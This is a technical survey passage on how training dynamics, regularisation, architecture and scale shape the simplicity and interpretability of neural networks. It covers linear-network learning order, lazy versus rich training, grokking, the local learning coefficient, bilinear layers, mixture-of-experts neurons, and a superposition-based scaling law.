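Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the task into components, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. The strength s of a component measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the data. Let a be the network's weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b its weight from there to the output pattern. The product u = ab is how much of the component the network has learned. If a and b start out equal, training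 in very small steps gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the step size. Growth is slow at first because u itself appears on the right-hand side. It then speeds up, and stops when u reaches s. The time taken to get from a small starting value u₀ to half of s is

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

Starting from u₀ = 0.001, a component with strength 4 reaches half strength at about 1.04τ, and one with strength 1 at about 3.45τ. When the stronger component is half learned, the weaker one is still below 1% of its full strength. If these are the only two components, the network's input-output map is close to rank 1 at that point, so a 100 × 100 map could be described with about 200 numbers instead of 10,000.

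This ordering depends on having more than one layer. With a single layer the equation is τ du/dt = s − u, and every component that starts from zero reaches half strength at 0.69τ, however strong it is. A third layer strengthens the bias. If all three layers start equal and u₀ is again 0.001, the weaker component has reached only 0.2% of its strength when the stronger is half learned, compared with 0.8% for two layers. Smaller starting weights also strengthen it, and in the two-layer network, lowering u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the 0.8% to less than 0.01%.

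Simon and colleagues say that gradient noise and weight decay also strengthen this bias. In the two-layer network, noise might do so because small batches give a noisy estimate of s, and the gradient multiplies that noise by the weights. A weight that rises by 10% on one step and falls by 10% on the next ends up 1% lower. Strong components grow fast enough to make up for this, but weak ones may not.

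Weight decay can make the low rank permanent. Without it, a network with enough hidden neurons eventually learns every component, including any that exist only because of chance patterns in the training data. Suppose that the loss for one component is ½(s − ab)², and that weight decay adds (γ/2)(a² + b²). When a and b are equal, the penalty is γu, so the best value of u is s − γ, or zero if s is smaller than γ. In a single layer the penalty is (γ/2)u², and the best value is s/(1 + γ), which is never zero. For γ = 0.5:

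| Strength in the data | Learned by one layer | Learned by two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The single layer shrinks everything by the same factor, while the two-layer network drops the weakest component and keeps most of the strongest.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and specially arranged starting weights. Saxe and colleagues found that it also closely matched simulations that started from small random weights. It was a reasonable approximation for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. The equation is a compact law for the order in which a network learns the components, but it requires the components and their strengths, which come from the data, as inputs.

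### Lazy and rich training

The network no longer learns strong components sooner than weak ones if one layer starts with large weights. In the two-layer linear network, a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Suppose a starts at 10 and b at 0. The network can then learn a component of strength 4 by raising b to about 0.4, while a moves only from 10 to 10.008. Strong and weak components both reach half strength at about 0.007τ. This is called lazy training, in which the internal representation barely changes.

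Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define it more generally. Training is lazy if the network behaves from start to finish like its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" shows that scale alone can cause lazy training, in which the weights stay so close to their starting values that a linear approximation of the network around those values remains accurate. Suppose a network's output starts at zero and we multiply it by a constant α. If α is 1,000, the weights need to move only about a thousandth as far to change the output by the same amount, so they can fit the data while the approximation still holds. Almost any network can train lazily in this way, whatever its width.

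Simon and colleagues reproduced one of the experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a network with three. They changed only α. With α at 0.1, the weights grew considerably and clustered around the smaller network's three directions. With α at 30, the loss fell although the weights hardly moved. One could describe the first network by sorting its neurons into a few groups. A description of the second would have to list a small change for each neuron, because the neurons still point in the random directions they started with.

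The rich solution is simpler in that it has fewer distinct features, even though its weights grew more. But the lazy network is easier to predict, because its training reduces to a linear problem. A compact theory of training therefore doesn't guarantee compact internals.

Lazy training also gave much worse results on photographs. Chizat and colleagues trained wide versions of two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet, on CIFAR-10. VGG-11 classified 89.7% of new images correctly with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. For ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. But the lazy networks did just as badly on the images they had trained on, so they had mainly failed to fit the data, rather than fitting it in a way that didn't generalise. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a linear problem that was hard to solve numerically, and mention a specially designed lazy network that reached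 77.4%.

The lazy and rich regimes are the ends of a continuous range. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, treats richness as a single adjustable quantity for very wide networks. A network's position on this range depends partly on choices, such as the size of the starting weights, that an engineer may have made for other reasons.

### Weight decay and grokking

Grokking is the usual test case for the effect of weight decay. A network that groks first memorises answers and later switches to a general solution. Both fit the training examples, so the loss on those examples doesn't obviously explain the switch.

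Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch from memorisation to generalisation by the weight norm each solution needs. Even after a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its loss by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The balance between these two pressures favours whichever circuit produces high scores with the smallest weights. If the general circuit is more efficient in this sense but slower to learn, the network will memorise first and generalise later.

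The squared weight norm needed to memorise examples grows with their number, while the norm needed for a general rule stays the same. Suppose each memorised answer adds 1 to the squared norm and the rule adds 3,000. The rule then adds less than memorising once there are more than 3,000 examples. This closely resembles comparing a table with a rule by description length, with weight norm in place of bits.

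Varma and colleagues predicted from this account that a network which had grokked would go back to memorising if they continued to train it on a much smaller dataset. They also predicted that a network trained near the crossover point might generalise only partly. They observed both effects, and in one case of partial generalisation the network got 83% of new examples right. These results support the theory well because nobody had reported either effect before.

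According to the theory, the strength of weight decay should affect how long grokking takes but not the crossover point. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks trained on modular addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 steps to generalise with a weight decay of 1.0 and about 98,000 with 0.1, and they never generalised without weight decay.

Too much weight decay prevents learning. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network with about 12,000 weights to add modulo 10, using ten random starts at each weight decay setting. The network grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. The best value also varies widely between setups. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that it was 0.001 for an MLP and 5.0 for a transformer trained with a different update rule. We can therefore predict little about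 how simple a network will be from its weight decay unless we also know the rest of its training setup.

### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can also grok without any penalty on their weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) argues that rounding errors had usually prevented networks from grokking without a penalty. To turn scores into probabilities, the training program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. As training scales up the scores to lower the loss, the right answer's term eventually becomes so much larger than the others that rounding drops them from the sum.

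In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so adding a much smaller number to 1 leaves it unchanged. If the right answer's score is 20 higher than a wrong answer's, the wrong answer's contribution to the softmax sum is e⁻²⁰ times the right answer's, and e⁻²⁰ is nearly sixty times smaller than 2⁻²³. If every wrong answer is that far behind, the computed loss is exactly zero, and training on the example no longer raises the right answer's score. Weight decay keeps the scores small enough to avoid this.

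The researchers replaced the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. Networks then generalised without regularisation on three standard tasks, including addition modulo 113, while their weight norm rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scaled up the scores, and networks generalised without the long delay.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm grew, and concludes that a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking. The result is strong evidence for that conclusion, but weaker evidence against the idea that training favours efficient circuits. Efficiency is the size of the scores relative to the norm, so a network can become more efficient while both grow. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that certain networks, trained on certain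 losses with no explicit penalty, approach the solution with the largest margin for a given norm.

Weight decay may help a network keep a general solution. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay grokked and then, much later, lost its ability to generalise. In the same experiment, the accuracy of a network trained with a weight decay of 0.01 stayed high.

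Researchers have also looked for an early sign of which solution a network will reach. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured the size of the part of the weights that doesn't affect a network's answers to the training examples. When only weight decay varied, this part was smaller early in the runs that later grokked. But when the comparison included other ways of training, no single threshold separated the networks that would generalise from those that would only memorise.

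### Penalties on wiring

Weight decay rarely makes a single weight exactly zero, because its pull weakens as the weight shrinks. A penalty on the absolute size of a weight pulls equally hard at every size, so it can remove connections completely. (The two-layer linear network dropped its weakest component for the same reason, since its penalty was proportional to u.)

In 2023, Liu and co-authors added a cost for distance, in a method called brain-inspired modular training. They gave each neuron a position in space and trained the network to minimise

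prediction error + γ Σ dᵢⱼ|wᵢⱼ|

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between two neurons and dᵢⱼ the distance between them. A weight of 0.5 across two units of distance costs as much as a weight of 1 across one unit. The program also swaps the positions of neurons when this shortens the wiring. Otherwise a useful neuron could remain stuck far from the neurons it needs to connect to. On formulas made of independent parts, the trained networks separated into groups of neurons with no connections between them.

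Any such penalty competes with accuracy, and γ sets their relative weight. Filan and co-authors, who measured how well networks divide into clusters, also tried training networks to be more clusterable, and reported little loss of accuracy in MLPs. The disadvantage was much larger for OpenAI's weight-sparse language models, partly because of hardware. Another possible reason is that a penalty on connections does little harm when the task already divides into independent parts. If so, the size of the disadvantage would itself be evidence about the task.

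### The local learning coefficient

Rank, weight norm and wiring length are all indirect measures of how much a network has learned. The local learning coefficient is closer to description length, because it measures how precisely one has to state the weights. Take all the settings of the weights near the trained ones for which the loss is at most ε higher. The volume of this region shrinks as ε does, roughly as

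V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

leaving out a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is small, even a strict limit on the loss leaves a large region, so a rough statement of the weights is good enough. Stating them takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits.

If the extra loss in a network with two weights is w₁² + w₂², the region where it stays below ε is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the extra loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value within its allowed range, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Specifying the weights precisely enough to keep the extra loss below 1/1,024 takes about 10 bits in the first case and 5 in the second. If the extra loss grew quadratically with every one of a network's d weights, as in the first case, λ would be d/2. Real networks can have a much smaller λ, because many changes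 to their weights hardly affect what they compute.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the coefficient to the minimum description length principle. It proves that, under idealised assumptions, encoding a model and then its data can take only about λ log n more bits than encoding the data when the process that produced it is already known, where n is the number of examples. With a million examples, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits.

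They then tested whether the coefficient predicts how far real models can be compressed. They rounded every weight in Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights and at various points in training, to one of a limited number of values. For each model, they found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with a larger estimated coefficient needed more values. Over much of training the relationship was close to a straight line, which explained 98% of the variation among the points included in the fit.

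This is encouraging, but both quantities rise during training, so anything else that rises steadily would fit well too. A comparison of equally accurate models trained with different settings would be a better test. Increasing a language model's loss by 0.5 also makes it considerably less capable. Urdshals and colleagues add that their estimates are sensitive to the estimation method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

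The rising coefficient means that Pythia models become more complex as they learn, so training doesn't minimise this kind of complexity over time. It could at most lead to the simpler of two solutions with the same loss. A compressed set of weights isn't an explanation either, since a model with 6.9 billion weights would still take up about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

### Whether training minimises any one measure

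Simon and colleagues write that researchers have precisely described the bias towards simple functions only in highly specific settings. They suggest that training might minimise weight norm, circuit size, or Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes the function). They also ask whether such minimisation might produce the sparse features and circuits that interpretability researchers study.

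Weight decay does not always favour the solution with the lowest rank. Suppose a two-layer linear network can fit its training examples with either one component of strength 3 or two components of strength 1 each. The first solution has the lower rank. But the weight decay penalty is proportional to the total strength, which is 3 for the first solution and 2 for the second, so weight decay favours the second.

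It is also possible that training doesn't minimise any measure of complexity. Without weight decay, a two-layer linear network passes through low-rank solutions before it learns every component, so researchers get a simple network only if they stop training early. In that case, the simplicity would come from the order in which the network learns and when training stops, and no property of the final solution would explain it.

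To settle the question, researchers could design small tasks with several known exact solutions, chosen so that each measure ranks a different solution as simplest. They would use each measure to predict the results before training. They would then vary the starting weights, weight decay, batch size and depth, train until the network stopped changing, and record which solution it reached. If a network repeatedly settled on one solution when another had the same loss and a lower value of the measure, that would rule out the measure for those settings. The researchers would also have to start some networks at the solution with the lower value and check whether they stayed there, since training might never have found it.

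If one measure of simplicity applied across many tasks and settings, it would be the kind of short general principle that proponents of learning mechanics hope for. If different settings required different measures, the theory would have to list the kind of simplicity each setting produces. That list could still be fairly short, and engineers could use it to choose settings that make networks easier to study.

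## How architecture and scale affect simplicity

A network's architecture and size determine what kinds of parts it has and how many, so they could affect both how much there is to describe and how easily a researcher can interpret the network.

### Layers that multiply

Each neuron in an ordinary MLP layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as replacing negative sums with zero. This makes the weights hard to interpret on their own, because the effect of one input depends on whether the others push the sum above zero. Researchers therefore usually run the network on many examples and study its activations.

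Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a layer without this problem. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here x is the list of inputs, W and V are tables of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. If w and v are one neuron's rows in the two tables, its activation is (w · x)(v · x). Multiplying this out gives a sum of products of two inputs, each with a coefficient that doesn't depend on the inputs. For instance, the coefficient of x₁x₂ is w₁v₂ + w₂v₁.

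Any output of the layer is a weighted sum of its neurons, so it is also a sum of such products. Their coefficients form a square table Q, with a row and a column for each input. A standard technique, eigendecomposition, rewrites the output as

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ · x)²

Each eigenvector eᵢ is a pattern in the inputs, and its eigenvalue λᵢ gives the size and sign of its effect. The patterns contribute separately, so a researcher can rank them by eigenvalue and ignore the weakest. If the output is simply x₁x₂, for example, there are two patterns:

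x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. When both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The output is therefore high only if both inputs are present.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit like this in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. It promotes words such as "good" when the current word is a negation such as "not" and the context would otherwise suggest a word such as "bad". Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A feature for negative sentiment activates their two patterns about equally, so it has little effect until a negation strengthens the pattern with the positive eigenvalue. The researchers picked this example because it was clear.

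They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits. Each digit had 512 eigenvectors, but keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. One eigenvector and its eigenvalue take 513 numbers, compared with 131,328 for the full symmetric table. The strongest eigenvectors were similar in separately trained networks. When the researchers added noise to the training images as regularisation, the eigenvectors looked more like digits and fewer of them mattered. The architecture makes the weights readable, but the number of eigenvectors needed to describe the network also depends on regularisation.

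The results for language models were less complete. In models with up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most output features with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves more than 40% of the variation unexplained. The output features also came from sparse autoencoders, so any faults in the autoencoders carry over to the analysis. A single layer multiplies only pairs of inputs, but each further layer multiplies the previous layer's products, so after six layers an output can contain products of 64 inputs.

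Bilinear models reached the same loss as models with a widely used type of layer when trained for the same amount of time, and only slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. Making transformers weight-sparse, as OpenAI did, reduced performance far more.

### Routing each token to a few experts

Many of the largest language models use another design, called a mixture of experts. Each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, the experts. A router scores them for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run:

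y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for experts the router doesn't choose. Engineers adopted this design to save computing power, but it could also reduce superposition, because two features that the router sends to different experts don't have to share neurons.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 models to compare neurons in mixture-of-experts models with those in ordinary models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, from between 1 and 64 neurons. In experts, the best single neuron was often nearly as good as a larger group, while single neurons in ordinary models did much worse. The advantage was largest in models that use a small share of their experts at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, had neurons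 more specific to single concepts than Mixtral, which uses 25%.

OLMoE and a related model both have about 7 billion weights, but OLMoE uses only 1 billion per token, while the related model uses all 7 billion. OLMoE's neurons were cleaner, so the total number of weights doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison favours experts in one respect, because the researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Suppose a neuron would respond to both closing brackets and French verbs, but the router sends French to other experts. In practice, the neuron will respond only to closing brackets. But that selectivity depends partly on the router, as Herbst and colleagues acknowledge, so an explanation of the neuron has to include the router.

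Researchers also disagree about what experts specialise in. Some earlier work suggested that they specialise in broad topics such as biology, and some suggested particular tokens or points of grammar. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label hundreds of experts and concluded that experts often carry out narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

Other results give less support for a compact description. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) decodes what 8,192 experts write to the residual stream and classifies about 65% of them as moderately polysemantic. Experts in early layers mostly handled syntax, while those in the last layers had the most specific meanings. Numbers were split among five groups of experts, including one for 1 to 9, one for 11 to 18 and one for 20 to 30, which takes longer to describe than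 a single group for all numbers would.

Specialisation also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how routers distribute Hebrew and English text among experts. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts were measurably specialised for one language, but in a Nemotron model only about a quarter were. The test was lenient, since a relative difference of 0.1 in average routing weight was enough to count as specialisation.

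An expert with a single label can also do other jobs. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks inside mixed experts at the neurons it associates with only one domain. It scores an expert's specialisation in a domain by dividing the domain's share of these neurons in that expert by its share across all experts. If law accounts for 10% of these neurons overall and 30% in one expert, that expert scores 3 for law. It specialises in law more than most experts do, but 70% of its single-domain neurons belong to other domains.

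Routing makes a mixture-of-experts model's behaviour on a particular input easier to explain, because most of the experts are inactive. It doesn't shorten the catalogue of mechanisms for the whole model, since every expert still needs an entry and many need several.

### The same algorithm without attention heads

Some mechanisms recur even in models that aren't transformers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a Pythia transformer with Mamba, a model of similar size trained on the same text. Mamba is a state-space model and has no attention heads. It reads tokens in order and updates a running state:

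hₜ = F_a(cₜ) ∘ hₜ₋₁ + F_b(cₜ)

Here hₜ is the state after token t, and cₜ combines information from that token and a few before it. F_a determines how much of the old state to keep, F_b determines what to add, and ∘ again means multiplying matching entries. An attention head can access any earlier token, but Mamba has to store in its state whatever it will use later.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a Pythia model and a Mamba model. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than changing the seed.

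This matching method is lenient because several Pythia features can share one match, which can be in any layer. The closest matches were also mostly simple features, such as those for a single punctuation mark. Correlations for more complex features were typically between 0.3 and 0.8.

Wang and colleagues also compared a mechanism called induction. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the model predicts "Potter". A transformer does this with two attention heads. The first copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". The second, at the later "Harry", attends to the token that followed the earlier "Harry" and copies it.

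Mamba relies mainly on its 17th layer. A component that blends neighbouring tokens combines "Harry" with "Potter" and writes the pair into the state. When "Harry" appears again, Mamba uses it to retrieve the pair. Both models store a pair and use its first member to look up the second, but Mamba writes the pair one token late, at the word after "Potter", and the researchers don't know why.

One sentence can therefore describe the algorithm in both models, but not where to intervene, because disabling it would require changing different tokens in each. Induction is also a basic skill that nearly every language model needs, so it may be more widely shared than most mechanisms.

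### Whether circuits persist as models grow

Researchers can also ask whether a mechanism they find in a small model still exists in a larger one. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at many points during training. In the task they studied most closely, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". The circuit works in three steps:

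1. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. A last group of heads copies "Mary" or lowers the score of "John".

Once this algorithm had formed, it persisted even when the heads that carried it out changed, so a description of the algorithm would have stayed accurate during training even as a list of the heads went out of date. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped after 30 billion, and other heads took over. The larger models used largely the same steps, but they had one type of head that the 160-million-weight model lacked.

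On all four tasks in the study, larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9. Larger models might do the same job in a more complicated way or divide it among more components. Later results from Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the number of components matters. Differences between their five Pythia models accounted for 92.3% of the variation in how well circuits performed. But the models with 160 million and 1 billion weights behaved similarly, and they have similar numbers of possible connections, about 11,000 and 10,000. The researchers caution that five models are too few to separate size from other differences.

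Small models can do all of these tasks, but Tigges and colleagues warn that tasks only large models can do may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### Whether single units become clearer

A larger network has more neurons, so it might be able to use each for a single feature. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea on nine image classifiers. The smallest, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), had 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some models had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million.

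Crowd workers saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that hardly activated it, then had to choose which of two new images would activate the unit more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor more training data improved this score, and two of the newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet. The 80% figure is also inflated because the two new images were the most extreme ones available, and scores fell sharply when the researchers made the choice harder.

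The experiment tested individual units, so it can't show whether features spread across many units became clearer. Its largest model is also tiny by current standards. But its result is consistent with the newer comparison between OLMoE and its dense counterpart, which uses seven times as many weights per token but doesn't have cleaner neurons. Extra capacity seems to help much more when the architecture keeps features apart than when every neuron is available for every input.

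### Whether analysis stays affordable

A larger network could contain the same clear circuits as a smaller one and still be impractical to study. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined this in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the correct answer to the matching letter. A version with 7 billion weights couldn't do this, although it had some of the relevant knowledge.

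Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, which makes 5,200 components. The final scores are the sum of these components' contributions, apart from a common scaling factor, so the researchers could measure every direct contribution without a separate run for each. Only 45 components supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers copied these components' activations from one question into a run on another, the model usually chose the letter that was correct for the first question.

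Some attention heads attended to the letter of the correct answer and copied it. Three dimensions of a head's queries and keys were enough for it to select among A, B, C and D. The four letters formed a tetrahedron, much as four classes do in neural collapse.

They guessed that these dimensions represented a position in a list, such as "second item". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the loss. When the labels were numbers, the heads hardly seemed to help. The heads apparently use both a general idea of list position and something specific to the usual letters.

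For this task, locating the important components took little compute, but working out what they meant was much harder. Later methods need even less compute for the search. The method Tigges and colleagues used scores every connection in the same number of runs regardless of model size, although each run takes more compute in a larger model. Anthropic's researchers have since traced circuits in commercial models, though most of their attempts gave no satisfying insight. Automated labels, such as those for experts, reduce the human work of interpretation, but researchers still need to test each label on unfamiliar inputs, which is where the account of Chinchilla failed.

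### A scaling law from superposition

Simon and colleagues list superposition among the possible explanations for scaling laws. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, develops this explanation with toy models like those that stored five features in two dimensions. The models are trained to recover n features, some more frequent than others, after compressing them into a much smaller number of dimensions, m.

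Under weak superposition, a model represents the most frequent features without interference and leaves out the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the omitted features. If the feature of rank i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)), where m is the number of dimensions. The quantization model uses the same calculation, with quanta in place of dimensions. The result depends heavily on α.

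Under strong superposition, the model stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. The error is the square of the false signal that one feature sends another, so it grows with the square of their overlap. The average squared overlap of a large number of evenly spread directions follows from simple geometry. A direction of length 1 has m coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so the average square is 1/m. The overlap with another direction is like one of these coordinates, so its square is also about 1/m. The exact value for n evenly spread directions is

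(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The interference is 3/8 for the five corners of a pentagon. For 50,000 directions, it is about 1/1,020 in 1,000 dimensions and 1/2,080 in 2,000, so doubling the width roughly halves it. In the toy models, the loss fell approximately in inverse proportion to the width for many different patterns of feature frequency, unless a few features were far more common than the rest.

Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated tokens as features and looked at the table that turns the residual stream into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between its rows fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses to

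L = C/m^a + constant

where the constant covers everything that doesn't depend on size, including the unpredictability of text. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so weak superposition would predict an exponent close to zero.

This is good evidence that language models are in strong superposition, at least in their last table of weights, but weaker evidence that superposition causes the scaling law. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and the transformer layers must contribute some of the loss. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that the layers' contribution happens to fall at a similar rate, but they don't derive this. Training models of several widths with the same depth would be a more direct test.

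If the explanation is right, a network can be disordered in detail and still follow a simple law. An embedding table with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions has about 205 million numbers. The law gives the average overlap between token vectors, but not which tokens overlap or what any direction means. The exponent is also less informative about the data than one might have hoped, because geometry fixes it at about 1 for many kinds of data. Proponents of learning mechanics could therefore explain the loss without making the computation any easier to describe.

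The law could still help people who study mechanisms. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap between unrelated directions is about 1/64, or 0.016. An overlap of 0.3 between two features is probably too large to be explained by lack of space, so a researcher should look for a connection between them.

Commercial incentives could favour either more superposition or less. Liu, Liu and Gore propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, which would probably make individual neurons harder to read. Mixture-of-experts designs may also improve efficiency while making neurons easier to read.

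### More room, but more to store

Larger models might be both simpler, because they have room for each feature, and messier, because they learn more rare cases. In the Chinchilla models, the number of weights grows roughly as the width to the power 2.5, so a model with 100 times as many weights is about 6 times as wide. Because it is also deeper, it has about 16 times as many neurons. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, as the quantization model assumes, the larger model would have learned 100 times as many quanta. Any two directions in it would interfere less, but there would be about six times as many quanta per neuron.

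New skills might take up fewer weights if they reuse what the network already has, as when Claude uses one feature for last digits in sums, citations and tables. The evidence from Pythia suggests that the algorithm for a simple skill stays about the same as models grow, but it doesn't show how much each further skill adds to the network's description.

To measure how architecture and scale affect simplicity, researchers would need a family of models of several widths and depths, trained on the same text. They would explain each model's predictions on a random sample of ordinary text, allow the same small increase in loss for every model, and count the bits in each explanation. Counting bits is better than counting components because a larger model may divide the same job among more attention heads.

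They would then separate the tokens that even the smallest model predicts well from those that only larger models do. If extra capacity makes networks simpler, the explanation for the first group should get shorter as the models grow. For the second group, they would measure how many bits each newly learned prediction adds to the explanation. If that number falls as the models grow, larger models are mostly reusing general mechanisms. If it stays constant or rises, larger models are mostly adding special cases, and the full description will keep growing roughly in step with what they learn.

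Current methods aren't accurate enough to show how architecture and scale affect simplicity. Even for a four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition lost much of what the model had learned late in training, and rare cases probably make up much of what an explanation would have to cover.
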